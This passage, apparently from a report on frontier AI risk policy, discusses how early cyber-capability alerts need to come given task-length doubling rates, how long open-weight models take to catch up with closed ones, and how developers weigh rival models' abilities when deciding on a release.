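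How early an alert needs to come depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, so a developer that makes a full assessment every six months would need the alert for METR's eight-hour tier to come at about 3.3 hours. AISI's later data gave doubling times of 67 to 91 days with a small token budget. At those rates, the length grows four- to almost sevenfold in six months, and the alert should come at 1.2 to 2 hours. More frequent assessments would allow a smaller margin. METR's example includes lighter tests each time the effective computing power used to train the model doubles.

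Such calculations assume steady progress. On Zero Energy, one model had no solves and the next succeeded in every completed run. An alert based on full solves could not have warned of this, because there was no intermediate score to trigger it. An alert based on partial progress might have done better, but a range without a planted path has no fixed list of steps to count. Anthropic faced a more general version of this problem. Its early policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't confidently predict whether a margin was large enough.

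### Open-weight models and warning time

A developer can't restrict or withdraw a model once its weights are public. AISI therefore treats the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap came from two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as a model released four months earlier, and on ranges it was about as good as one released seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has many more of them. But the ranges are more relevant to multi-step intrusions, and if the range result is accurate, defenders have almost twice as long as the narrow tasks suggest. However, AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance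 from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be somewhat shorter than it measured.

Many defenders can't use all of this time, because the count starts when a closed model comes out and they don't have access to its full abilities that day. OpenAI initially gave only a small group access to Astra for advanced security work. If an organisation waited two months for access and needed three more to find and repair its weaknesses, it would use up a five-month gap. Developers can give defenders more usable time by granting them early access and by announcing a threshold decision as soon as they make it, as OpenAI did in August, almost four weeks before Astra's release.

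The lag also affects how long a closed model's safeguards remain worthwhile. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. If they do, its release probably adds little risk. METR's example requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model, since there is little point in closely guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

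But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. A company might relax its safeguards because a rival had, and the rival might then cite that company. Anthropic accepts the argument from other developers' models in some circumstances, but if that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rival models.

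A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to make the threshold decision before publishing them, because it can't add safeguards afterward that users are unable to remove. It should also use a larger safety margin, because other people will keep building better scaffolds and paying for longer runs once the weights are public. The decision should therefore depend on what the model could do with the tools available a year or two later. A failed run on a cyber range on the day of release, with an ordinary scaffold and a modest budget, is weak evidence about that.
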